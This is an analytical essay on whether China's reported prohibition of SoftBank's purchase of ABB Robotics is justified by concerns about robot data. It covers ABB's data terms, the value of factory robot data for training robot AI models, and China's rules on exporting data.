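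Under the terms, ABB owns "device data", meaning data about how an ABB machine or program is working, such as diagnostics. Everything else that ABB measures or the customer supplies is the customer's content. The customer keeps its rights in that content, but ABB, its affiliates and its subcontractors may use it to improve products and develop new ones, and ABB owns what they develop. The clause does not mention AI, but it seems to cover training a model for a new robot product.

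A gearbox alarm is clearly device data, and a program the customer wrote is clearly the customer's content. Joint positions and torques are harder to classify. They describe how the robot is working, which favours ABB, but they also reveal the customer's manufacturing process. The definition does not make clear which matters more.

These rules are specific to ABB's contracts. CMS's *Data Act and Physical AI* explains that the European Union's Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data and requires manufacturers to design robots so that users can access measurements and sensor data. ABB has therefore committed to asking European users of its connected electrical products for a licence to use their data, but the Act does not protect factories in China.

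A sale to SoftBank would change who could use the data, even if the terms stayed the same. ABB may transfer its contracts to a successor without asking customers. The successor's affiliates would include any company that owned at least half of it and any other company under the same control, so SoftBank and the companies it controls would gain the right to use customers' content for product development.

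OpenAI would not qualify as an affiliate, because SoftBank would own only about 13% of it. The terms would still let the robotics business hire OpenAI as a subcontractor without notifying the customer. The business would own device data, so it could share them with OpenAI without hiring it. A confidentiality clause protects customers' information for five years after they disclose it, except for uses that the contract permits.

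### How many robots ABB can reach

This access could matter little if most of ABB's robots are not connected or if customers hold the data themselves. The available figures give this objection some support. In about 2018, ABB had connected 7,000 robots at more than 750 sites in 40 countries, according to Robotics and Automation News' *ABB claims to have connected 7,000 of its industrial robots*. That was fewer than one in five of the more than 40,000 robots it had delivered with built-in connectivity. The same 7,000 would be less than 2% of the more than 430,000 ABB robots installed today.

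ABB does not seem to have published a newer total. *ABB Robotics* (2021) reports that by August 2021 more than 1,000 customers could link their robots to ABB's cloud through Connected Services, but a customer might have anywhere from one robot to several thousand. The connected share has probably grown since 2018, because the newer controllers can connect automatically and monitoring is free under warranty. Control Global puts the price after the warranty ends at $250 per robot a year, which may lead some customers to drop out.

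There is no current public count of ABB's robots in China either. In 2013, ABB celebrated the 20,000th robot it had made there. China now accounts for about 30% of ABB's robot business, according to trend.at's *China blockiert ABB-Robotik-Deal mit SoftBank* (2026). If it also has 30% of ABB's worldwide installed base, that would be about 130,000 robots. The real number could be lower if China's share used to be smaller, or higher if Chinese customers buy cheaper models. The estimate is compatible with the size of the market, since factories in China were already running more than a million robots of all makes in 2021.

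If only 2% of 130,000 robots were connected, ABB could still reach 2,600 machines in China. At Volvo's plant in Chengdu, ABB installed 270 robots, about a tenth of that number, and linked them to Connected Services for remote monitoring. A full motion log from those robots, at the rate in the earlier example, would come to about 420 gigabytes a day, though there is no evidence that ABB collects one.

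Low connection rates therefore limit how much data ABB receives, but they do not make the first premise false. The point that customers hold the data is stronger for images and for programs they back up on their own servers than for diagnostics, which ABB receives and owns.

The data ABB collects could also change. Its terms allow it to make reasonable changes to its services and to update the software it supplies with them remotely, with or without notice. A new owner might therefore be able to collect more detailed data from robots that are already online. Officials judging SoftBank as a future owner had reason to consider that possibility as well as ABB's current practices. However, a manufacturer worried about its secrets could switch off the connection and keep its robots running.

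## Whether factory robot data can train AI models

The second premise is that data from ABB's robots would help train AI models. Most of the data ABB describes collecting is alarms and condition readings, which would be of little use in training a model that controls robots. Recordings of robots using cameras or force sensors to handle unpredictable parts would help much more, but ABB would probably have to set out to collect them.

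Robot foundation models are large AI models trained on data from many robots and tasks so that they can control different machines. An ordinary factory robot repeats a program that an engineer wrote for one job, whereas a robot foundation model generates a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction in words.

### How a robot model learns

In imitation learning, the most common method, a model learns to copy recordings of a task, often made while a person steers the robot by remote control. Training software splits each recording into pairs of an observation and an action. The observation is what the robot sensed at one moment, usually camera images and joint positions, and the action is what it did next. The model predicts the action from the observation, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded actions (Potter, 2026, *How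 to Train Your Robot*).

*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mimic Robotics and the carmaker BMW taught a two-armed robot to take foam covers out of a bin and put them in a row of slots. Each training example contains five video frames from about the last second, the current state of the arms and hands, and an instruction to pick up a cover and fill the row from left to right. The model learns to predict the operator's next 20 movements, which take about 1.3 seconds. If the operator moved the hand down and to one side to free a cover from under another, but the model predicts a movement straight down, the software shifts the prediction towards what the operator did. The next example can start a fraction of a second later, so an hour of recording at 15 steps a second yields up to 54,000 overlapping examples.

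Written as a formula, training looks for the model that will

minimise Σ −log π(action | observation)

where the sum runs over all the examples in the demonstrations. The policy, π, is the model's rule for choosing actions, and π(action | observation) is the probability it gives to the recorded action after that observation. If this probability is 0.9, the example adds only about 0.1 to the total. If it is 0.1, the example adds 2.3. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, states the same goal the other way round, as maximising the log of the probability. Because movements are continuous, both Xiaomi and Mimic in practice use a method called flow matching, in which they add random noise to the recorded movement and train the model to predict how to remove it.

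In the formula's terms, joint data describe the action but only a small part of the observation. Without the matching images, a model could learn a path but not when to take it.

Developers usually pre-train a model on a large, mixed collection of recordings, then fine-tune it on a smaller set made with a particular machine or for a particular job. Xiaomi pre-trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, then used about 10,000 hours, mostly from robots, to adapt it to robot bodies and spoken-style instructions. It then fine-tuned the model for four new tasks, such as refilling a printer, using another 36 hours of data in total. The model succeeded in 75% of attempts at these tasks. π0.5, a widely used model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 40% after Xiaomi fine-tuned it on the same recordings. These percentages are rough because there were only ten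 attempts per task.

### Why robot data is scarce

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to Potter. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. There is no comparable public stock of robot recordings, because people publish what they write but hardly anyone records the position and grip of their hands during a task such as packing a box.

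Developers therefore have to make the data or find it. Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, gives the most closely matched data because the recording comes from the machine that will do the job. But every hour of recording takes up a robot and an operator. The operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

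Simulation is much cheaper than collecting data from real robots. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes how the American company Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid robot practise walking over millions of attempts, after which the real robot could walk too. Figure said it got years of practice in a few hours. Bending cables and parts that catch on each other are harder to simulate, and many factory jobs involve them.

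Video of people is plentiful, but it does not record force or show how a robot should move its joints. CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes one attempt to get around this. Xiaomi instead gave people handheld grippers with cameras and sent them into homes, offices, shops and industrial sites. It collected all 100,000 hours of its pre-training data this way, without using a robot.

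The remaining source of training data is robots already at work, which a buyer of ABB Robotics would get. Customers pay for the machines, and the recordings are a by-product. Sereact, a German company that makes AI for warehouse robots, trains on more than 25,000 hours of data from its customers' sites and only about 400 hours of teleoperation, according to *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026).

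### More data and more varied data

Xiaomi tested how much the amount of data matters by pre-training copies of one model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. It then gave each copy the same training on robot data. It trained another copy without the gripper recordings. Xiaomi then had robots do four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places and with objects that were new to the models.

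| Hours of gripper recordings | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Each additional hour of data helped less than the one before, but performance was still improving at 20,000 hours. A meta-analysis of 327 papers, cited in *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), found a similar pattern across the field. Performance generally follows a power law, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by about the same proportion.

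Hours alone are a poor measure of the data's value for training, though. According to the same survey, the field's most consistent finding is that variety matters more than volume, although few experiments vary the two separately. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from large imitation-learning experiments, in which adding new objects and places often helped more than making more recordings under the same conditions.

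A formula for repeated data shows how quickly repetition can lose its value. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a law from research on language models also predicted the errors of a robot model:

effective data = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times the developer repeats it, and R\* is a constant that the researchers estimate from experiments. If R\* were 10, each repetition would be worth about 10% less than the one before, and one hour of data would be worth at most 11 hours of unique data, however many times the developer repeated it.

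The law describes a model trained on the same recording many times. A welding robot that makes the same weld 1,000 times a day produces 1,000 slightly different recordings, because parts and temperatures vary. But the recordings are so similar that the thousandth probably adds very little to what a model learns.

### From one robot to another

ABB's robots would be more useful to other developers if a model could apply what it learned from them to different machines. In 2023, a group of laboratories tested this with a shared dataset, Open X-Embodiment. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) reports that the dataset combined recordings of 527 skills from 22 robots at 21 institutions. A model trained on the shared data beat the laboratories' original methods in four of the five settings where they had few recordings of their own. Where a laboratory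 already had plenty, the model did no better than one trained for that laboratory's robot.

Since then, companies have gathered far larger private collections, partly because public data transfers poorly to different robots. *A1* (2026) reports that models pre-trained only on open robot datasets often did much worse on the researchers' own machines, which had different hardware, controls and cameras.

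*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compared several kinds of data for teaching a robot to clear a table. Recordings from the robot itself led to 65% success, and recordings of people doing the task led to 25%. Data from a UR5, a light industrial arm made by the Danish company Universal Robots, also improved on the starting model's results, but by less than the robot's own data did.

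Having a similar task seems to matter more than having a similar robot. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes experiments, mostly in simulation, in which a robot learning to pick and place objects drew mainly on other pick-and-place skills, even when they came from a different arm. The robot also relied less on skills from a separate set of simulated tasks as it received more examples of its own. On one task, those skills' share fell from 42% with 10 demonstrations to 25% with 50.

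Differences in robots' hands can limit the reuse of training data more than differences in their arms. Chisari and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a model previously trained mainly on data from robots with two-fingered grippers, for car-making tasks. With grippers, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, the same as Mimic's own model. On a robot with many-fingered hands, and over a wider set of tasks, it succeeded in 27.6%, compared with 82.8% for Mimic's model. Data from ABB's arms, fitted with a gripper or a suction cup, would therefore probably be more useful for training another industrial arm than a humanoid with fingers.

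### Tests on factory tasks and working fleets

The BMW experiment is among the most relevant to ABB because it used real production parts. The researchers found about 40 suitable jobs in car factories that people still did by hand. They collected 296 hours of recordings covering 31 tasks, such as clipping a cable to a door panel. For the foam covers, they compared models given 1 to 32 hours of robot demonstrations. Mimic's model reached 45% success with one hour of demonstrations and 95% with eight. The two competing models reached 70% and 82.5% with all 32 hours.

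The low figures somewhat understate how much factory data the model used. Before the test, Mimic's model had learned from video of the whole industrial collection, including the foam-cover task, and from millions of hours of general video, but not from the matching robot movements. The result suggests that factory video is valuable even without a record of the robot's joints. ABB's condition monitoring provides roughly the reverse, a record of the joints without video.

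Engineers at a Siemens factory in Erlangen had less success. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned π0.5 to put a transparent bag of accessories into a box with two industrial UR7e arms. They used 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of data, including 242 that showed the robot recovering from a mistake. The final success rate still fell short of the engineers' expectations. In 65% of the failures they analysed, something from the bag was left lying on top of the product. Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view, which more recordings from the same cameras would not have fixed.

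Sereact's results are more encouraging for learning from working robots. Its fleet has recorded more than 500 million attempts to handle objects, along with images, forces and suction-cup pressure. The company selected 10 million of them for variety and examples of failure. In four tests on Universal Robots arms, its model scored 95% to 98%, while π0.5 scored 40% to 70%.

Unlike the others, Sereact's model also predicts several possible futures and picks the best before it moves, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. But choosing among futures seems to explain only part of the gap. Sereact's model still scored 96.2% with a single predicted future, compared with 99.6% when it could choose among 30.

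*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether a robot fleet can improve from its own work. Up to 96 identical two-armed robots packed phones and accessories into boxes, using a shared model that people had already trained. Staff marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Whenever a robot failed, the software searched for successful attempts that had gone through a similar situation and trained the model on those more often. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% on two robots that had contributed no data.

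In a smaller version of the experiment with 16 robots, the model reached 86.7%, but when the researchers left out the search and trained on randomly chosen successful attempts, it fell to 64.2%, well below where it had started. Training with only eight robots also made the model worse than at the start. Raw logs from working robots can evidently harm a model if nobody selects them carefully. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of more robots from that of more data.

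Data from working robots can also improve narrower software. Amazon developed a model that adjusts how its warehouse robots pick up packages, and *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports 20% fewer failed picks over more than 2 million attempts. Another Amazon project, *DeepFleet* (2025), trains a model on the movements of whole fleets of mobile warehouse robots to predict congestion and plan routes. ABB's alarms and maintenance records could similarly be used to train a model to predict when a gearbox will fail. Such a model would be useful to ABB, but far less capable than one that can do factory work.

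### What ABB's robots could add

When SoftBank announced the purchase, *SoftBank Acquires ABB Robotics in $5.4 Billion Bet on Physical AI* (zhangxinyue, 2025) argued that ABB's robots generate "massive operational data" that would be critical for training physical AI. The robots would send back data as they worked and improve as the models learned from it.

The main objection to training on factory data is that most factory arms make no decisions. Engineers arrange the work so that each part arrives in the same place and the arm follows the same path each time. The arm's log therefore has few of the features that mattered in the experiments: varied objects, images that show why the arm moved as it did, and mistakes followed by corrections. A model might learn less from a million hours of spot-welding data than from a few hundred hours recorded with Xiaomi's grippers.

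Data from robots that use a camera to pick loose parts from a bin is more useful for training, because each pick is different. In force-controlled assembly, the robot uses force readings to guide a part into a tight fit, and those readings show how contact differs when the part jams. Recordings of failures are also useful if they show what happened next, especially if a worker stepped in to correct the robot. ABB's service engineers see many such cases.

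Even a small share of ABB's robots could produce a lot of this data. If ABB can reach 2,600 robots in China, the low estimate given earlier for its connected machines, and one in 100 does camera-guided work, 26 robots could supply recordings. If they ran 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, they would produce 156,000 hours, more than Xiaomi's whole pre-training collection. But they would cover at most a few dozen jobs, while Xiaomi's volunteers and staff went to many places. ABB would have to add sites to gain variety, because running the same robots for longer would not help much.

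It would also need the customers' cooperation, and a manufacturer would have good reason not to share camera images. The fleet experiment needed people to judge each attempt, although a factory may get this information more easily from its quality checks. Sereact uses force and suction readings to track whether a pick is going well.

Robot programs and simulation models could also help train AI models, although they are not recordings. ABB has some of both through its backup and engineering services. A developer could run a customer's program in the matching simulation to produce images and movements together, which would supply the missing half of each training pair. Programs are also text, so they might help a language model learn to write new ones. None of the experiments above tested either use, but both would suit a company that already trains models on computer code.

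### OpenAI's robotics work

In 2026, OpenAI wanted data from real robots. It had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said a shortage of data was one reason (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). OpenAI formed a new team in 2024 and worked with Figure until February 2025.

By 19 September 2026 OpenAI was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026). Some were for managers and engineers who would run a large, permanent operation to collect data from real robots. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI was building a humanoid robot and that the "brain" was harder to make than the body, according to Parvez's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026).

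On 13 November, nine days after SoftBank received the prohibition, Shao reported that OpenAI had broken up its robotics team and moved the members into larger research and product groups. OpenAI said it had not given up on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models, but they later found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. Some of the tests behind this change were run in simulation, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026).

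If a general model can already control a robot, OpenAI may need less robot data than it once thought. It probably still needs data on contact and force. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did well on coarse movements but succeeded in only 10% of attempts at a puzzle task that required precise contact. Force-controlled assembly in a factory would provide this kind of data, but from arms that are very different from a humanoid. OpenAI was also preparing to record its own data.

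The Chinese reviewers could have read the job advertisements before they decided, but they may not have known about the reorganisation. The public evidence in early November made it reasonable to think that OpenAI would want data from industrial robots, though nobody had reported a plan to get it from ABB.

Two of SoftBank's other robotics investments were also more obvious customers for data from ABB's arms than OpenAI was. Skild AI makes models for controlling robots, and Berkshire Grey automates warehouses, so both could use the data more directly than a developer of humanoids could. SoftBank Group said it would combine ABB's machines and expertise with the technology of its other robotics investments.

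ABB had AI projects before SoftBank's offer. In 2020 it announced a partnership with Covariant, an American developer of AI for warehouse picking, and in 2024 it bought Sevensense, a Swiss company whose technology lets mobile robots navigate with cameras. Picking robots and camera-guided mobile robots are more likely than welding arms to produce the recordings that AI developers want.

### How China collects its own data

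Chinese companies are investing heavily in robot data. Besides its gripper recordings, Xiaomi collected more than 7,200 hours of data from its own mobile and two-armed robots in homes. The 96 robots in the phone-packing experiment came from AgiBot, a Shanghai company that has also published a large collection of robot recordings. Potter describes data-collection factories where people do nothing but steer robots through tasks. A state-backed centre for training humanoid robots opened in Shanghai in January 2025 with more than 100 machines.

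These efforts make it more plausible that officials would see robot data as a national asset, since Chinese companies pay to produce it. They also weaken the case that ABB's data is irreplaceable. A foreign developer could also have people collect data with handheld grippers, and Xiaomi's results suggest that this works well for household tasks.

Factories are harder to recreate for research. Chisari and colleagues say that limited access to specialised parts, fixtures and machines hinders research on industrial tasks, and they got access by working with BMW. A robot maker with thousands of industrial customers is more likely than most to find such partners.

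### Which data would matter

| Data | Likely value for a model that controls robots |
|---|---|
| Alarms, temperatures and hours of use | Almost none, though they could train a model to predict breakdowns |
| Joint movements from fixed programs | Low, because the logs are repetitive and lack images |
| Robot programs and simulation models | Uncertain, but possibly high if a developer combines them |
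| Images and movements from camera-guided work | High if they cover many products and sites |
| Force readings from difficult assembly | High for the same kind of task, especially with images |
| Failures and the corrections that follow | High if someone selects them carefully |

The case for training AI models on the data ABB already has is therefore weak, but it is much stronger for the data an ambitious owner could collect. If SoftBank persuaded even a few hundred factories to share images and movement data from varied work, it would have a collection that few competitors could match. Buying the business would not be enough, because collecting this data would take years of negotiation and new equipment.

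Robots in China would supply only part of such a collection. About 70% of ABB's robot business is in other countries, where SoftBank could record car assembly or warehouse picking without China's permission. Losing the Chinese data would matter most for products that factories make mainly in China, because a model learns best from tasks similar to its own.

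## Whether a new owner would send the data abroad

Chinese law lets companies send most industrial data abroad without approval. The main exceptions are personal information and "important data", and in November 2026 the government was still drafting a national standard for deciding which industrial data count as important. So SoftBank might have been able to legally send much of the data from ABB's Chinese robots abroad. Officials could worry about that even if they expected SoftBank to obey the law.

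### What companies may export

The main statute is the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). This covers both a robot's joint log and an engineer's handwritten notes. The law requires the authorities to grade data by the damage a leak or misuse could do, and to draw up catalogues of important data.

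The State Council's Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, define important data more precisely, as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Data may qualify because of the field, group or region they come from, or because they reach a certain precision and scale. Records that are harmless individually could therefore become important once a company has gathered enough of them.

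A company that wants to send important data abroad must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. The administration's Measures for the Security Assessment of Outbound Data Transfers (2022) require the company to first assess why the foreign recipient wants the data, how sensitive the data are, and whether the recipient's promises and safeguards would protect them. The company then applies through the provincial office. Article 14 requires a new application if control of the exporter or the recipient changes in a way that affects the data's security.

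In March 2024 the administration relaxed the system. Companies now have to seek an assessment for data as important only if the authorities have notified them, or announced publicly, that the data are important (*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translated by Hao, 2024). The new rules also exempt data from "transnational manufacturing" that contain no personal information or important data, a category that includes much of what a multinational robot maker handles.

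Free trade zones may write their own lists of restricted data, and companies in a zone may export any data not on its list. One Beijing development zone's list, expanded in October 2026, includes AI training data among its fields, according to the business news site Yicai. The list does not apply to companies elsewhere, but it shows that some Chinese authorities were already treating the export of AI training data as a separate issue.

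The assessment can block an export, though most applicants pass. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had completed 44 assessments involving important data and refused seven, according to its answers to companies' questions, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. In those 44 cases, companies had asked to export 509 items of important data, and the administration allowed 325 (64%).

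Several rules changed in 2026, but none of the changes settled the status of robotics data:

- A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January, with fines for companies of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*.
- New rules on risk assessment took effect on 20 August. They spell out how companies that handle important data must periodically assess the risks and report them, as Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* explains.
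- In mid-November, about two weeks after the prohibition, a national standards committee asked for comments on a draft catalogue of important data for industry, according to Xinhua's *6项数据相关国家标准征求意见* (2026). Three government departments had called for such a standard in June, as Yicai reported.

The authorities may already have told ABB privately that some of its data are important. If they had not, ABB risked little by leaving the data unclassified. In May 2025, according to AmCham China, the American chamber of commerce there, the Cyberspace Administration issued guidance for companies in fields that had no standard or filing rules. Such a company would not face a penalty merely for failing to identify important data if it had received no notice, as Conventus Law also reports.

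### ABB was already a foreign owner

The biggest problem with the reported reason is that ABB is foreign too. Its Chinese robotics business has a parent in Zürich, and its 2020 terms already let it export customers' content if the customers consent. The Data Security Law and the network data regulations apply to anyone who handles data in China, so SoftBank would have faced the same rules as ABB. It might also have had to repeat any assessment that ABB had passed.

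On this view, the sale would have replaced one foreign owner with another without changing the data's legal protection. Protection that was good enough under ABB should have been good enough under SoftBank, and if it was too weak, China could have strengthened it for every robot maker.

One reply is that the rules leave a lot to the owner's discretion. ABB may have been free for years to export large amounts of ordinary robot data but had little reason to, because it used the data mainly to maintain robots. SoftBank was buying the division to combine robots with AI. An owner with that plan might record more data, keep it longer and send it to laboratories abroad, all within the same rules.

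How strong the motive would be depends on who receives the data. SoftBank would own all of the robotics business but only about 13% of OpenAI, so it would bear the full cost of any trouble in China and receive about an eighth of OpenAI's gain. If it simply gave the data away, it would come out ahead only if

0.13 × G > p × L

where G is the yearly gain to OpenAI, L is what SoftBank would lose each year if the authorities punished the transfer, and p is the chance that they would. Suppose the punishment was the closure of the Chinese business. If China earns 30% of the division's operating profit, in line with its share of the business, L is about $83 million. With certain punishment, the data would have to be worth about $640 million a year to OpenAI. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, $64 million would be enough.

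For a legal export, p is close to zero, so almost any gain would justify it. OpenAI could also pay for the data, and then the robotics business would profit directly. But ABB could also sell data to OpenAI, without owning a stake in it. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and its partnerships make a deal more likely, but they aren't necessary. SoftBank would have a stronger motive to send the data to a robotics company it owned outright, because it would keep the whole gain.

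A second reply is that China would struggle to enforce its rules. Chinese authorities depend heavily on companies to identify and declare important data. A day's joint log from one robot is small enough to send over the same encrypted connection as routine diagnostics. The Data Security Law provides for legal liability when data handling abroad harms China's security, but Chinese officials cannot inspect an American data centre. They also could not easily tell from a finished model whether its developer had trained it on recordings from a particular factory.

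The Chinese authorities would find it harder to detect a violation than to punish one. The fine for illegally exporting important data starts at only 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but they can also suspend a business or revoke its licences. In *The Manus Decision* (2026), which concerns a different deal, the American law firm Morgan Lewis argues that China's power over companies based abroad depends on their remaining ties to the country, such as staff, customers and revenue. ABB Robotics has plenty of these ties.

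The third reply is that knowledge can leave China even if the data stays. Engineers in Shanghai could train a model on Chinese recordings and send only the model to a laboratory abroad. They could also explain to foreign colleagues how a customer solved a difficult assembly problem. ABB's engineers can already give such explanations, but an owner building robot foundation models would have more use for both the explanations and the trained model.

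Together, the replies make it plausible that more data would leave China under SoftBank than under ABB. They give much weaker support to the idea that SoftBank would send data to OpenAI, because SoftBank would receive only a small share of OpenAI's gain.

### Four ways for data to leave

The rules are easier to judge when applied to specific transfers. In each case below, a robotics business in China sends something to a parent company or laboratory abroad.

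Copying camera footage to a foreign server is clearly an export of data, but the business may not need approval. If the footage shows a robot packing kettles while a few hundred workers pass by over the year, and the authorities have not listed such images as important data, only the workers' personal information could trigger an assessment. The threshold is 1 million people, or 10,000 if the information is sensitive, so one factory would fall far below it. The business would still have to meet its ordinary privacy duties, such as telling the workers about the transfer, and sensitive images could require a standard contract with the recipient. It could avoid most of these requirements by blurring the faces.

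The authorities would probably treat footage from a factory that makes missile parts as important data, or even as a state secret. Battery plants, chip factories and shipyards fall between these extremes. The law clearly covers the copying but doesn't make clear which of these factories' images need approval.

**Aggregate fault statistics.** A monthly table showing how often each type of gearbox fails is among the least sensitive data robots produce. It contains no personal information, and the 2024 exemption for multinational manufacturing seems to cover it, so the business can almost certainly export it without asking permission. Statistics from enough factories to show how busy an entire strategic industry was might be an exception, because data can become important through scale, but a table of gearbox failures reveals far less than that.

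A developer that trained a model in Shanghai could leave all the video in China and still take abroad much of what the model had learned from it. The developer would do this by taking the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. A model with 3 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes. The 26 camera-guided robots in the previous section's example would produce about 280 terabytes of compressed video in a year, nearly 50,000 times as much.

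A file of model weights records information, so it counts as data under the broad definition in the Data Security Law. But neither that law nor the 2024 provisions mention models, and it is unclear under them whether training on important data makes the weights important data too. A model usually cannot reproduce a given factory's layout on request, which is a reason to treat it differently from the footage. It may still contain the manufacturing skill that a competitor wants.

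Technology export controls fit this case better than the data rules, which do not clearly cover it. The International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal* warns that companies may need approval to move core AI models, source code, training methods and know-how out of China. The analyst Ke Yan, commenting on the same deal to Newsweek, argued that regulators treat model weights developed in China as a technology export. A robot-control model would need a licence only if it fits an item in the catalogue of restricted technologies, which the government was revising when it prohibited the ABB purchase.

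China's rules on sending data abroad still apply when an engineer in another country views logs stored on a server in Shanghai. The government's 2026 guidelines on vehicle data count it as a cross-border transfer when a company lets foreign entities query, retrieve or download data stored in China, as China Daily (2026) reported. The NDRC, the agency behind the ABB decision, was one of the eight bodies that issued the guidelines, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, so it had already endorsed this view of remote access.

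The guidelines are for the car industry, but China Briefing's *China’s New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* explains that the underlying export rules also apply to other industrial sectors. Viewing robot logs remotely therefore almost certainly counts as an export. As with footage, the business needs approval only if the logs contain important data or enough personal information. The data rules would be of little practical use if the engineer flew to Shanghai, read the same logs there and went home with a better idea of how the factory worked.

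### What harm the exports could do

No official has publicly said what harm China wanted to prevent. When AFP asked about the case on 5 November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred the reporter to the competent authorities, according to Yicai. The reported concern about AI training could involve two different kinds of harm.

One danger is the exposure of sensitive factories. A foreign military could use a simulation model of a shipyard's production line to learn how quickly the yard builds ships and which machine's loss would disrupt production most. A single file might be enough, even if it were useless for training AI, and even maintenance records could do some damage. But only a small share of factories are this sensitive, and China can protect them individually by classifying their data as important or telling them to disconnect their robots. The danger also existed under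 ABB, whose engineers had the same technical access.

The other harm is that the data could help a foreign competitor in AI. The competitor would benefit from having thousands of hours of recordings of varied work, including work in ordinary factories with no secrets worth protecting, though no single recording would matter much. If a foreign developer used the recordings to build robots that could do the same jobs, Chinese robot makers might lose sales and China might lose some of its advantage in manufacturing.

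China's data rules address the risk of exposing factories much better than they address competition in AI. The test is whether a leak or misuse could *directly* endanger security or the economy, and a recording of a robot packing kettles plainly could not. A large collection of such recordings might count as important because of its scale, but its effect on the economy would still be indirect. A security review of foreign investment can cover more, since China's definition of national security includes economic development. If officials cared mainly about AI competition, it would make sense for them to act against the purchase rather than rely on controls over each export.

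Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese officials care whether a new owner would send the data abroad. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told AFP that the Manus decision was meant to remind entrepreneurs not to transfer sensitive know-how abroad without government approval. Zhang is an outsider and was discussing a different case, but her reading matches the Financial Times' report that officials asked whether ABB's intellectual property had to stay in China.

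The competitive harm is also the more speculative of the two, because it depends on recordings that SoftBank would have needed years to collect. An official could reasonably answer that a security review has to consider future harms, because the government can't easily reverse a sale after approving it. But that argument would justify blocking almost any buyer with an AI strategy.

### Conditions instead of a ban

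The Security Review Office can clear a purchase with conditions, so the data concern justifies a prohibition only if conditions would have failed to address it. For example, the office could have required SoftBank to store the data in China, submit to outside audits and not share data with OpenAI.

Requiring storage in China would have changed little by itself. ABB's terms already provide for data centres inside the country, and an engineer abroad could still look at data on a server in Shanghai. An effective condition would also have to cover access. For example, a Chinese operator could hold the passwords and encryption keys and let foreign staff in only for a particular repair, with a record of everything they opened.

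A ban on sharing data with OpenAI would address the reported fear most directly, but if it named only OpenAI, SoftBank could easily get around it by giving the recordings to Skild AI, or by training a model itself and licensing that model to OpenAI. A better condition would forbid anyone to use the Chinese data for AI training outside China, and would put the same restriction on models trained on that data. SoftBank could still train models in Shanghai for use in Chinese factories.

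Auditors could make both promises more credible by comparing the volume of outgoing traffic with what maintenance normally requires, checking who had opened which files and inspecting the records of training runs. A company that copied 280 terabytes of video would have trouble hiding it from a competent auditor with full access. Auditors would be much less likely to notice a 6-gigabyte model among ordinary software files, and they could not check what an engineer remembered.

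China could also have restricted exports of the data without SoftBank's agreement. The authorities could have notified the robotics business that its camera footage, programs and detailed logs were "important data", if they met the legal definition. Every export, including remote viewing from abroad, would then have needed an assessment, and the Cyberspace Administration could have refused permission. The Data Security Law also provides for security reviews of data handling that may affect national security, and for export controls on certain kinds of data. These measures would have worked whether ABB or SoftBank owned the business.

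Conditions on the purchase would probably have dealt with the exposure of sensitive factories. They would also have made a large transfer of data slow, risky and fairly easy to detect, though they could not have ruled out every benefit to a foreign AI developer. The threat of a forced sale would have been a much stronger deterrent to breaking the conditions than the fines for illegal exports. The claim that only a prohibition would work is therefore the weakest part of the data argument. It holds only if officials would accept almost no risk of leakage, or if they distrusted SoftBank too much to accept any promise from it.

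SoftBank may have had a reason to refuse strict conditions. Under them, it would have paid for a Chinese business whose data it could not combine with the rest of its AI work. But it would still have received the profits from selling robots in China, and it could have used data from other countries as it liked.

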